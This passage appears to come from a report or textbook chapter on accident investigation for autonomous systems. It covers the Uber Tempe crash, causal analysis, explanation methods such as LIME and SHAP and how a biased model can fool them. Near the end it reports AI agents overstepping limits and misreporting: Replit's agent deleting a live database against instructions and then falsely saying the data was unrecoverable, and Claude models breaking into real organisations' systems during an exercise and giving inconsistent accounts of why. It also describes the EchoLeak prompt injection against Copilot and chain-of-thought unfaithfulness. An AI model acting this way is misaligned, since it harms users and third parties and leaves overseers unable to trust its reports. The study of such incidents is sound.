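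At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer right, around the object. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as one in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or by increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

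Two rules then determined what the car did. The first was a delay that Uber called "action suppression". The software held back the brakes for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not warn the driver when the delay began.

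The second rule applied once the delay was over. The software would brake as hard as permitted only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had looked up about a second before the crash, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

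### Testing the candidate causes

The usual test for a cause is whether the accident would have happened "but for" that event. It works well for the safety driver's inattention. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. In the car's video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see considerably more than the video showed.

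Another candidate is the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was in control. Volvo simulated the crash with this system on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, the car slowed down enough for her to walk past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a woman who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car's speed was also at the edge of the system's range for pedestrians, which ended at 43 miles per hour. Even so, the results are strong evidence that switching the system off mattered.

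Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would have priority. From then on, Volvo's emergency braking remained active during tests.

The evidence is weaker for the lost tracking history. At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its class changed. According to Uber, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. This suggests that Uber had fixed the problem, but it doesn't show which change fixed it. The new version differed in many ways, and if it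 classified her correctly from the start, it may not have needed the retained history. Running the old software with only the retained history added would have been a cleaner test.

Each company tested its own product and had an interest in the result. The NTSB reported both results and attributed them to the companies.

All three candidates can be causes at once. The car had several safeguards, and any one of them might have prevented the woman's death, so each failure passes the "but for" test. The test is a poor way to find the main cause of an accident because every necessary condition passes it.

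### Two causes that were each enough

The "but for" test has a more serious problem when two causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. In the Tempe crash, this problem arises in explaining why the car didn't brake hard between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact.

One answer is the delay, which blocked braking for exactly that second. But if Uber had removed only the delay, the software would presumably have applied its other rule at once, calculated that permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and started a gradual slowdown instead. If Uber had removed only the rule against braking to soften an impact, the delay would still have blocked the brakes for that second. The car wouldn't have braked hard in either case, so under the "but for" test neither the delay nor the rule caused the lack of hard braking, which can't be right because the two together fully explain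 it.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that deals with such cases. It starts from a causal model *M*, which is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another, and from the background circumstances *u*. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of variables *X* with the actual values *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

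1. (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both really occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables *W*, with actual values *w*, and an alternative value *x′* such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. If we change *X* and hold *W* at the values it really had, the outcome doesn't occur.
3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions. This keeps irrelevant events out of the cause.

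The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, and the arrows mean that we set a variable to a value by hand. The ordinary "but for" test is the special case in which *X* is a single variable and *W* is empty.

We need three variables to model the missing second of braking. *D* is 1 if the delay was in force, *R* is 1 if the rule against braking to soften an impact was in force, and *N* is 1 if the car did not brake hard. Either the delay or the rule was enough to prevent hard braking, so the equation is *N* = *D* ∨ *R*, where ∨ means "or". In reality, all three variables were 1.

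If we set *D* to 0, *N* is still 1, whether we leave *R* alone or hold it at its actual value of 1. *D* by itself therefore fails the second condition, and *R* fails it for the same reason. If we set both to 0, *N* becomes 0, so the pair (*D* = 1, *R* = 1) is the actual cause, and each rule is part of it. Under an earlier version of the definition, from 2005, we can also set *W* to values it didn't actually have, within limits, so each rule counts as a cause by itself. Either version implies that an engineer should change both rules, as Uber did after the crash.

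A car travelling at 43 miles per hour needs about 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and 1.2 seconds before impact the woman was only about 22 metres ahead. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, a rough calculation gives an impact at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39, even without the delay and the rule. The delay and the rule therefore explain why the car didn't brake hard, and perhaps part of the force of the impact, but probably not why the car hit her.

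An investigator also can't use the definition to check whether the model is correct. The equation for *N* comes from Uber's description of its design. If the software worked differently, the conclusion would be wrong even if we applied the three conditions carefully.

### From the software to the company

Some researchers expect a good record of a car's reasons to settle most of an investigation. In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) imagine a collision between an autonomous car and another vehicle at a crossroads. They argue that a stored history of the car's actions and explanations would help investigators understand which vehicle made the wrong decision.

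The Tempe data was close to such a history. At 3.9 seconds before impact, a faithful explanation would have been "vehicle in the left lane, not in my path", and anyone who knew the object was a woman with a bicycle would have spotted the mistake. But that explanation would not have shown why the only safety driver was watching television, or why nobody at Uber had noticed that she did such things.

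The NTSB gave those questions more weight than the software's mistakes. It found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

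That statement leaves out the wrong classifications. In its detailed findings, the NTSB treated them as a risk that Uber had failed to manage. Everyone expected experimental software to make mistakes, so safety depended on what happened when it did.

There is strong evidence that Uber supervised the driver poorly. She spent almost 11 minutes looking down at the console, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap that evening, on the same road, she once looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely reviewed such recordings. It had also stopped sending a second operator on test drives, so the driver had more to do and nobody in the car to notice if she neglected it. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. This doesn't show that she was inattentive then, but Uber had little means of knowing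 because it seldom watched its recordings.

Winfield and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model to describe accidents like this. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In Tempe, the slices were the software, the Volvo's brakes, the driver, the company's supervision and the state's rules. An explanation of the software's states precisely describes the holes in only one slice.

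One could object that the NTSB put too much weight on the driver. Winfield and colleagues cite M. C. Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zones" for cases in which human operators take the blame for errors that were not entirely in their control. The driver clearly neglected her job, but Uber had made her the main safeguard in an emergency, even though decades of experience with autopilots had shown that people supervise automation badly. The NTSB's recommendations support this reading, since they concern regulators and the company instead of individual drivers. The NTSB asked for mandatory federal safety assessments, and for a review in Arizona of each developer's plan for inattentive operators before testing begins. It also doesn't assign blame or legal liability, which are separate from the cause.

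### A care robot that raised no alarm

When Winfield and colleagues wrote their chapter, no agency like the NTSB existed to investigate accidents involving robots in homes. They proposed a procedure for doing so and applied it to a fictional case. A woman called Rose climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, falls, and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her. Her care robot, which should have called for help, is wandering around the flat.

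The imaginary investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the housing complex, and extract 24 hours of data from the robot's recorder. They find that the robot kept losing its wireless connection to a hub that linked it to the flat's other sensors. The robot had reported the problem, but only by asking aloud for help, and Rose probably didn't understand the request. The cleaner had regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet.

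The investigators arrange these facts with why-because analysis, a method developed by Peter Ladkin and others. They put the accident at the top of a graph and link it down to the events, conditions and omissions that led to it, using a "what if not" test for each link. Rose's case requires two graphs. The graph of the fall shows that the robot did not cause it, and the graph of the missing alarm shows four ways the robot might have detected the fall, all of which failed.

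This case has the same difficulty as the missing second of braking. If Rose had worn her bracelet, the alarm would still have failed, because the bracelet also sent its signal through the hub. Undamaged sensors wouldn't have helped either, since the robot needed the hub to raise the alarm. A strict "but for" test would therefore count neither the unworn bracelet nor the disinfectant as a cause. The investigators still recommend that the robot remind Rose to wear the bracelet and that the cleaner stop using disinfectant on the robot, though their more urgent advice is to give the robot a backup connection. Both recommendations are sensible, because either problem could stop the alarm next time, when the hub is working.

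Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and its solution, so the case illustrates the procedure but does not test it. To test and refine it, they planned to stage three accidents using a real care robot, educational toy and autonomous vehicle. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators, and the investigators would have to work out what had happened from the evidence. The researchers believed these would be the first experiments on accident investigation in social robotics.

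### Incidents involving software agents

When a software agent makes an error, there is no wreckage and often no witness, so investigators depend mainly on digital records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for such cases, based on methods for analysing human error in fields such as aviation. The framework divides the possible causes into three groups.

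System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's input and connects it to its tools). Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed, interpreted, decided or acted. They arise from the system and contextual factors and lead most directly to the incident.

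The agent from the previous section, which cancelled Tuesday's care visit instead of Thursday's, shows what each group might contain:

| Group | Possible cause of the wrong cancellation | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | A recent update made the model worse at handling dates | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The calendar tool returned the wrong entry | User's request, data the agent received, the tool's version, state and errors |
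| Cognitive errors | The agent found the right entry but cancelled another | Written reasoning, outputs and actions |

The agent's written reasoning, outputs and actions can also provide evidence about the first two groups, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only as a label for observable flaws and don't assume that agents think like people. The label needs care because "the agent misunderstood the request" may only restate the mistake. It explains the mistake only when an investigator can show what led to the misunderstanding.

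Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem after security researchers found and reported it. Public information showed that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and the outgoing data. It didn't show whether the model had misidentified the hidden commands as the user's own or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. An investigator would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences to determine which failure occurred, and the two would call for different remedies.

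Developers may not keep this information for long. At the time of the paper, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases.

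The framework lists possible causes, and investigators still have to test each one. With a software agent, they can do this more directly than the NTSB could, by rerunning the same task with one thing changed. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to preserve the model version, settings and tool data for this purpose. Outputs vary between runs, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the agent cancels the wrong visit in 30 of 100 runs with the employee's original wording, and in 2 of 100 with a clearer request. The wording would then explain most such errors, although investigators couldn't be certain that it caused Tuesday's error.

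The framework's list of factors omits supervision by the organisation that uses the agent, a gap that the Tempe case makes easy to see. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, but an investigator who stuck to it might fix the wording of the request and never ask why the care company let an agent cancel visits without anyone checking.

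## Methods for explaining a learned model's wrong output

The record of the Tempe crash shows that Uber's software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but not what in the sensor data led to that mistake. Similarly, when the care robot's log contains only "curtain 0.71, person 0.22", it doesn't show what in the image led to those scores. Engineers who have kept the image and the exact version of the network can try to find out with post-hoc explanation methods.

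Some of these methods fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input. Others assign each part of the input a share of the output, or search for the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. Many don't need access to the network's weights, because they only feed the network altered inputs and compare the outputs.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

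Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. An engineer who wanted to know why the robot took the woman's dressing gown for a curtain would use it as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make several thousand copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
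3. Run every copy through the network and note its score for "curtain".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the visible patches, using no more than, say, ten of them.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME finds the simple model *g* that minimises Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)]² + Ω(*g*). Here *f*(*z*) is the network's score for an altered image *z*, *g*(*z′*) is the simple model's estimate from the list of visible patches, *π*(*z*) is the weight given to *z*, and Ω(*g*) penalises complicated models.

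If the patches with the largest coefficients cover the folds of the gown, the network probably confused one hanging fabric with another. If they cover the window behind her, it relied on the background. Ribeiro and colleagues give a real example: Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds have.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME is faithful by applying it to text classifiers that used at most ten words for any decision, so they knew which words those were. LIME found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence for small models, but nobody has a similar list of the inputs behind a large neural network's decisions.

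The method also has limits that its inventors acknowledge. If a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of patches can express that. A linear model may also fit badly if the network's behaviour changes abruptly near the input. The random sampling of copies is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions users not to overlook the uncertainty it adds. An investigator can at least run LIME several times and ignore patches that don't recur.

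### Dividing the output among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output. The share of input *i* is

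*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs, *S* runs through every group of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in *S*. The bracket on the right is the change in that expectation when we also learn *i*. The fraction on the left averages these changes over all the orders in which we could learn the inputs.

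Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that add up shares in this way, only the Shapley value combines three properties. The shares sum exactly to the payoff, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Twenty inputs form over a million groups, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of those groups.

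The formula doesn't specify how to calculate *v*(*S*). Most models can't run with an input missing, so missing inputs must be filled in somehow, and the method chosen can change the explanation. Suppose a car brakes hard for a pedestrian who is walking along the pavement and never steps into the road. Its software computes a braking score from two inputs: whether the object is a pedestrian (*A*) and whether its path crosses the car's (*B*). The software set both to true, but *B* should have been false. The score is 1 if *B* is true and 0 otherwise, so *A* has no effect on it. In the data, *A* and *B* are each true half the time, and they agree in 80% of cases.

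One way to fill in a missing input is to draw it independently of the known one. The other is to draw it conditionally, from cases that match the known input. The expected scores are:

| Known inputs | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *A* is true | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *B* is true | 1 | 1 |
| Both are true | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, learning *A* never changes the expected score, so *A* gets 0 and *B* gets 0.5. With conditional filling, learning *A* first raises the expected score by 0.3, because pedestrians' paths usually cross the car's in this data. Learning *A* second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives *A* 0.15 and *B* 0.35.

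The independent answer shows what the model used, which means engineers must repair the path prediction to prevent another false alarm. An investigator who read the conditional answer the same way might also have them retrain the pedestrian classifier, which would not change the braking. But 0.15 is a correct measure of how much the label helps someone predict the score. That can matter in an audit for discrimination, where a model may not use race but may use a postcode closely related to it.

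Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally but offer independence as an assumption that simplifies the calculation. Two SHAP programs can therefore give different answers, and a report that cites SHAP should state how the missing inputs were filled in. Filling them in independently also gives the model combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a pedestrian moving at motorway speed.

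### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Such an explanation resembles the "but for" test from accident investigation, except that it concerns the model's output rather than the whole accident.

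To find a counterfactual, a program starts from the actual input *x* and searches for an altered input *x′* that minimises

*λ* [*f*(*x′*) − *y′*]² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *y′* is the desired output and *d* measures the distance between the two inputs. The program increases *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all inputs after dividing each by the input's typical spread in the data (the median absolute deviation). This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs. For the braking score, the smallest change is to make *B* false, while changing *A* alone would do nothing.

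The choice of distance affects whether the suggested changes are realistic. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes that would make each prediction average. With an unscaled distance, the search produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student. After they scaled the inputs, it produced realistic grades. For Black students with low predictions, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

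The same program's counterfactuals never changed a white student's race, although the network used race for every student. An input may therefore still have affected the output even if the counterfactual doesn't change it.

Counterfactuals are harder to use for images because changing many pixels, each too slightly for people to see, can often change a network's classification. The smallest change that turns "curtain" into "person" might be a faint speckle across the whole picture, from which an investigator would learn almost nothing. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

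### Heat maps that ignore the model

Engineers often explain an image classification with a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated importance. Many of these methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the model's score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. The maps tend to look convincing because they outline the object.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map after each layer. In the other, they trained a network to memorise shuffled image labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change considerably in both tests.

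Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps produced by several explanation methods changed when a network's weights were randomised. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps showed no change even when the weights were entirely random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. With another method, Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several parts of the network. The signs of the pixel values had changed, but someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed this.

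Later work qualifies this result somewhat. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test in which researchers combine images to control where the relevant objects are. Guided Backpropagation passes this test. The paper also reports that explanations for one object detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed the study's own randomisation tests. Because the results depend partly on the test images and the network, investigators have reason to run the tests on the network they are investigating.

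Passing the test has limited value because it shows only that the map responds to the model. The problem also occurs with tabular data. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a classifier to detect breast cancer from such data with 96% accuracy, and another copy on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart.

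### Methods that contradict each other

An investigator who tries several methods may find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for example about which inputs mattered most or whether an input had counted for or against the result.

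Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One contained seven facts about each of several thousand criminal defendants, together with risk ratings from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were defendants for whom the two methods' rankings of those facts were negatively correlated. The methods disagreed more on news articles. When the researchers compared each method's 11 most important words, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

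For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. Patches may be a more stable unit than pixels, but LIME and this version of SHAP also calculate their explanations in a similar way, so neither independently confirms the other.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because two correct calculations can answer different questions, as the braking example shows. But people seldom choose a method by the question it answers. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

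### Conclusions that an attribution cannot support

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions don't, in general, predict how a model's output will change when an input changes, though people often read them that way. Increasing an input with a large positive share may not raise the output, and an input with a share of zero may still matter.

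Suppose a model computes a braking score from the car's speed alone, and at 40 miles per hour the score equals its average over the data. The shares assigned to the inputs must sum to the difference between the actual score and the average, so speed gets 0. It gets 0 whether the score rises steeply, falls steeply or stays flat at 40 miles per hour.

The theorem covers every method whose shares sum in this way and which treats each input separately when the model simply adds up their effects. Someone uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of accepting the first when that one is true. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

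specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

if we take the worst case over all the models that a reasonably flexible neural network can represent. A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Trained networks might not match the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks for each and used attributions to judge which way an input should change and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They then checked these judgments by varying the input and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients did better on simple tabular data, but on images, where the researchers treated every pixel as an input, no method clearly beat chance.

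*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions, which score single inputs, can fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated. It also shows that attributions to whole groups of inputs can succeed in such cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. An investigator who wants to know whether the car would have braked at a lower speed can enter lower speeds and check the score. This is slower when there are many inputs, but the investigator observes the model directly.

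### Explanations from a party with something to hide

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how someone can deliberately make these methods give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP feed the model altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the altered inputs, then built a model that used a biased rule for real inputs and a harmless rule for altered ones.

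For the COMPAS data, the biased rule rated African-American defendants as high-risk and all others as low-risk. The harmless rule used a meaningless input that the researchers had added. On defendants the model had not seen before, LIME ranked the meaningless input as the most important in every case, although the model's decisions all matched the biased rule. The attack on SHAP removed race from first place in 84% of cases, and the disguised model's decisions matched the biased rule in 91%. When the harmless rule combined two meaningless inputs, the attack removed race from first place in 67% of cases.

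Researchers are still looking for defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one. The attack disguises the model's behaviour only on altered inputs, so a simple comparison of this model's real decisions by race would have revealed its bias immediately.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can change an explanation without such tricks. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank and a customer who wants to contest a refused loan. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the baseline data and, within limits, the model itself. Each choice is defensible and can change the explanation.

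In experiments on a standard dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a bank could disclose whichever was least embarrassing. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even where both models had made the same decision. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve their legal purpose in such disputes.

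Bordt and colleagues' case is strong where the opposing side receives only the explanation. If Tesla had given the plaintiffs in the Benavides case a chart of SHAP values instead of the crash data, they could not have checked whether another method gave a different explanation. The further claim that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason matters less to an investigator, because there is a definite answer to whether the output would have changed if one input had been different, even though there may be no unique way to divide the credit among twenty inputs. The company has considerably less discretion if the other side can run the model and choose its own tests. Bordt and colleagues also consider direct tests of a model's decisions more useful than tests of its explanations.

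### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. As Slack and colleagues summarise her argument, post-hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful and present correlations instead of information about the original computation. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. It might be a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests, or a formula that adds up a few weighted inputs. If the braking model above were interpretable, people could see that it ignores *A* without arguing about how to fill in missing inputs.

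How much accuracy an interpretable model sacrifices, if any, depends on the task. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. A model that is easy to investigate but causes more accidents would be a poor choice. On a diabetes dataset, however, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear model performed about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the two agreed on 94% of predictions. This is only one small dataset, but the result is a reason for an organisation to try an interpretable model before claiming that it needs a complex one.

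Perception is a harder case for Rudin's position. A reader can interpret a weight for "income" but not a weight for the brightness of one pixel, because the same pixel may show a face in one image and a wall in the next. A readable braking rule is of limited help if it depends on a neural network to recognise pedestrians, just as the care robot's logged rule about curtains didn't explain why it mistook the dressing gown for a curtain.

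Designers can still keep the unreadable part small. If a network only detects objects and predicts their paths, and readable rules decide what the car does, investigators can check the two parts separately. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software produced object classes and predicted paths as intermediate steps. *Sum-of-Parts* instead uses neural networks that base their outputs on groups of inputs and attribute the outputs to those groups. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a linear model is impossible to follow when hundreds or thousands of inputs matter.

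### Finding a cue that many errors share

Post-hoc methods are most useful when engineers want to find a fault in their own model and can look at many outputs. A typical fault is reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it, so that it would learn to use snow as a cue. They then showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten of the classifier's outputs, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Every student saw the explanations, so part of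 the change may have come from taking a second look. But the effect is large, and the explanations correctly identified the classifier's reliance on snow.

In another experiment, the spurious cues came from real data. A classifier that sorted online posts as Christian or atheist was right 94% of the time on posts from the same collection as its training data, but only 57% of the time on web pages from elsewhere. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without training in machine learning to delete irrelevant words from the explanations, and retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took each person less than four minutes, the classifier did much better on the new web pages.

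These successes are compatible with the near-random results of Bilodeau and colleagues, who tested single pixels and small changes to them. The snow, by contrast, covered large patches and largely determined the classifier's output. Post-hoc methods may well detect a strong, visible cue and still fail to measure a weak one.

Suppose the maker of the care robot collects 300 images in which its robots mistook a person for an object. Engineers run LIME on all of them and find that patches of striped fabric have large coefficients in 180. That stripes cause the errors is still only a hypothesis. The engineers should check how often stripes also appear in the explanations of correct outputs, because a pattern that is equally common there wouldn't explain the errors. They should then photograph the same people in the same poses, with and without striped clothes, and run the pictures through the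 network. If it mistakes people for objects in 40% of the pictures with stripes and 3% of those without, the engineers have evidence of a cause that doesn't depend on LIME.

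## Asking a language-model agent why it erred

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can answer questions about its own mistakes. If the care company's agent cancels Tuesday's visit instead of Thursday's, the employee can type "Why did you do that?" and get a fluent reply within seconds. This reply is one possible source of explanation. Another is the chain of thought, the text the model wrote as it reasoned before cancelling the visit. Investigators with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computed while processing the request.

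An agent's explanation of its error can conflict with its chain of thought. For example, the agent may reply that the request was ambiguous even though its chain of thought contains the right date. Both texts may also differ from the computation that selected the wrong entry.

### Answers given afterwards

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had "panicked" when it saw empty results. It also told him that he could not recover the data, but he later recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

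Lemkin could check the agent's answer about recovery by trying it, and the answer was false, but he had no similar way to check its claim that it had panicked. People who delete something by mistake often write that they panicked, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same explanation whether or not anything in its computation resembled panic.

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text it already has. When someone asks about an earlier action, that text includes the conversation, the actions taken, and sometimes the chain of thought. The model can infer a plausible reason from this material, much as an outside reader of the log could. Its developers trained it to give answers that people find helpful, but they usually had no record of the true causes of its actions that they could use to correct its explanations.

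Such an answer may still give an investigator something to check. If the calendar agent says the calendar listed Tuesday's visit under Thursday's date, the log of the tool's response will show whether the calendar did.

Anthropic asked its own models follow-up questions after four real incidents, which it assessed in September 2026. In each incident, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

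Mythos 5's answers about this were inconsistent. It was more willing to admit possible harm when the questioner told it that no outside observer would see its responses. When asked directly why it had acted as it did, it gave the simulation as its reason 56% of the time, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The incident was the same in every interview, so the variation must come from the wording of the questions and from chance. An investigator who asked only once could not have noticed this variation.

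Consistent answers can also be wrong. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an unrelated third party's machine. When Anthropic questioned the model, it said 79% of the time that the machine was a target built for the exercise, and otherwise that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. According to SC Media, it never said that the owner was probably an outsider, although its chain of thought had considered that possibility at one point during the run.

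### What a chain of thought leaves out

The chain of thought has an advantage over a later answer because the model wrote it before acting, so the outcome could not have influenced it. The text can also affect the action, since the model continues from its own reasoning. But it may omit some of what affected the action.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models mention a hint that influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. This is the "but for" test applied to a single answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. Both mentioned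 it less often on the harder of two sets of questions.

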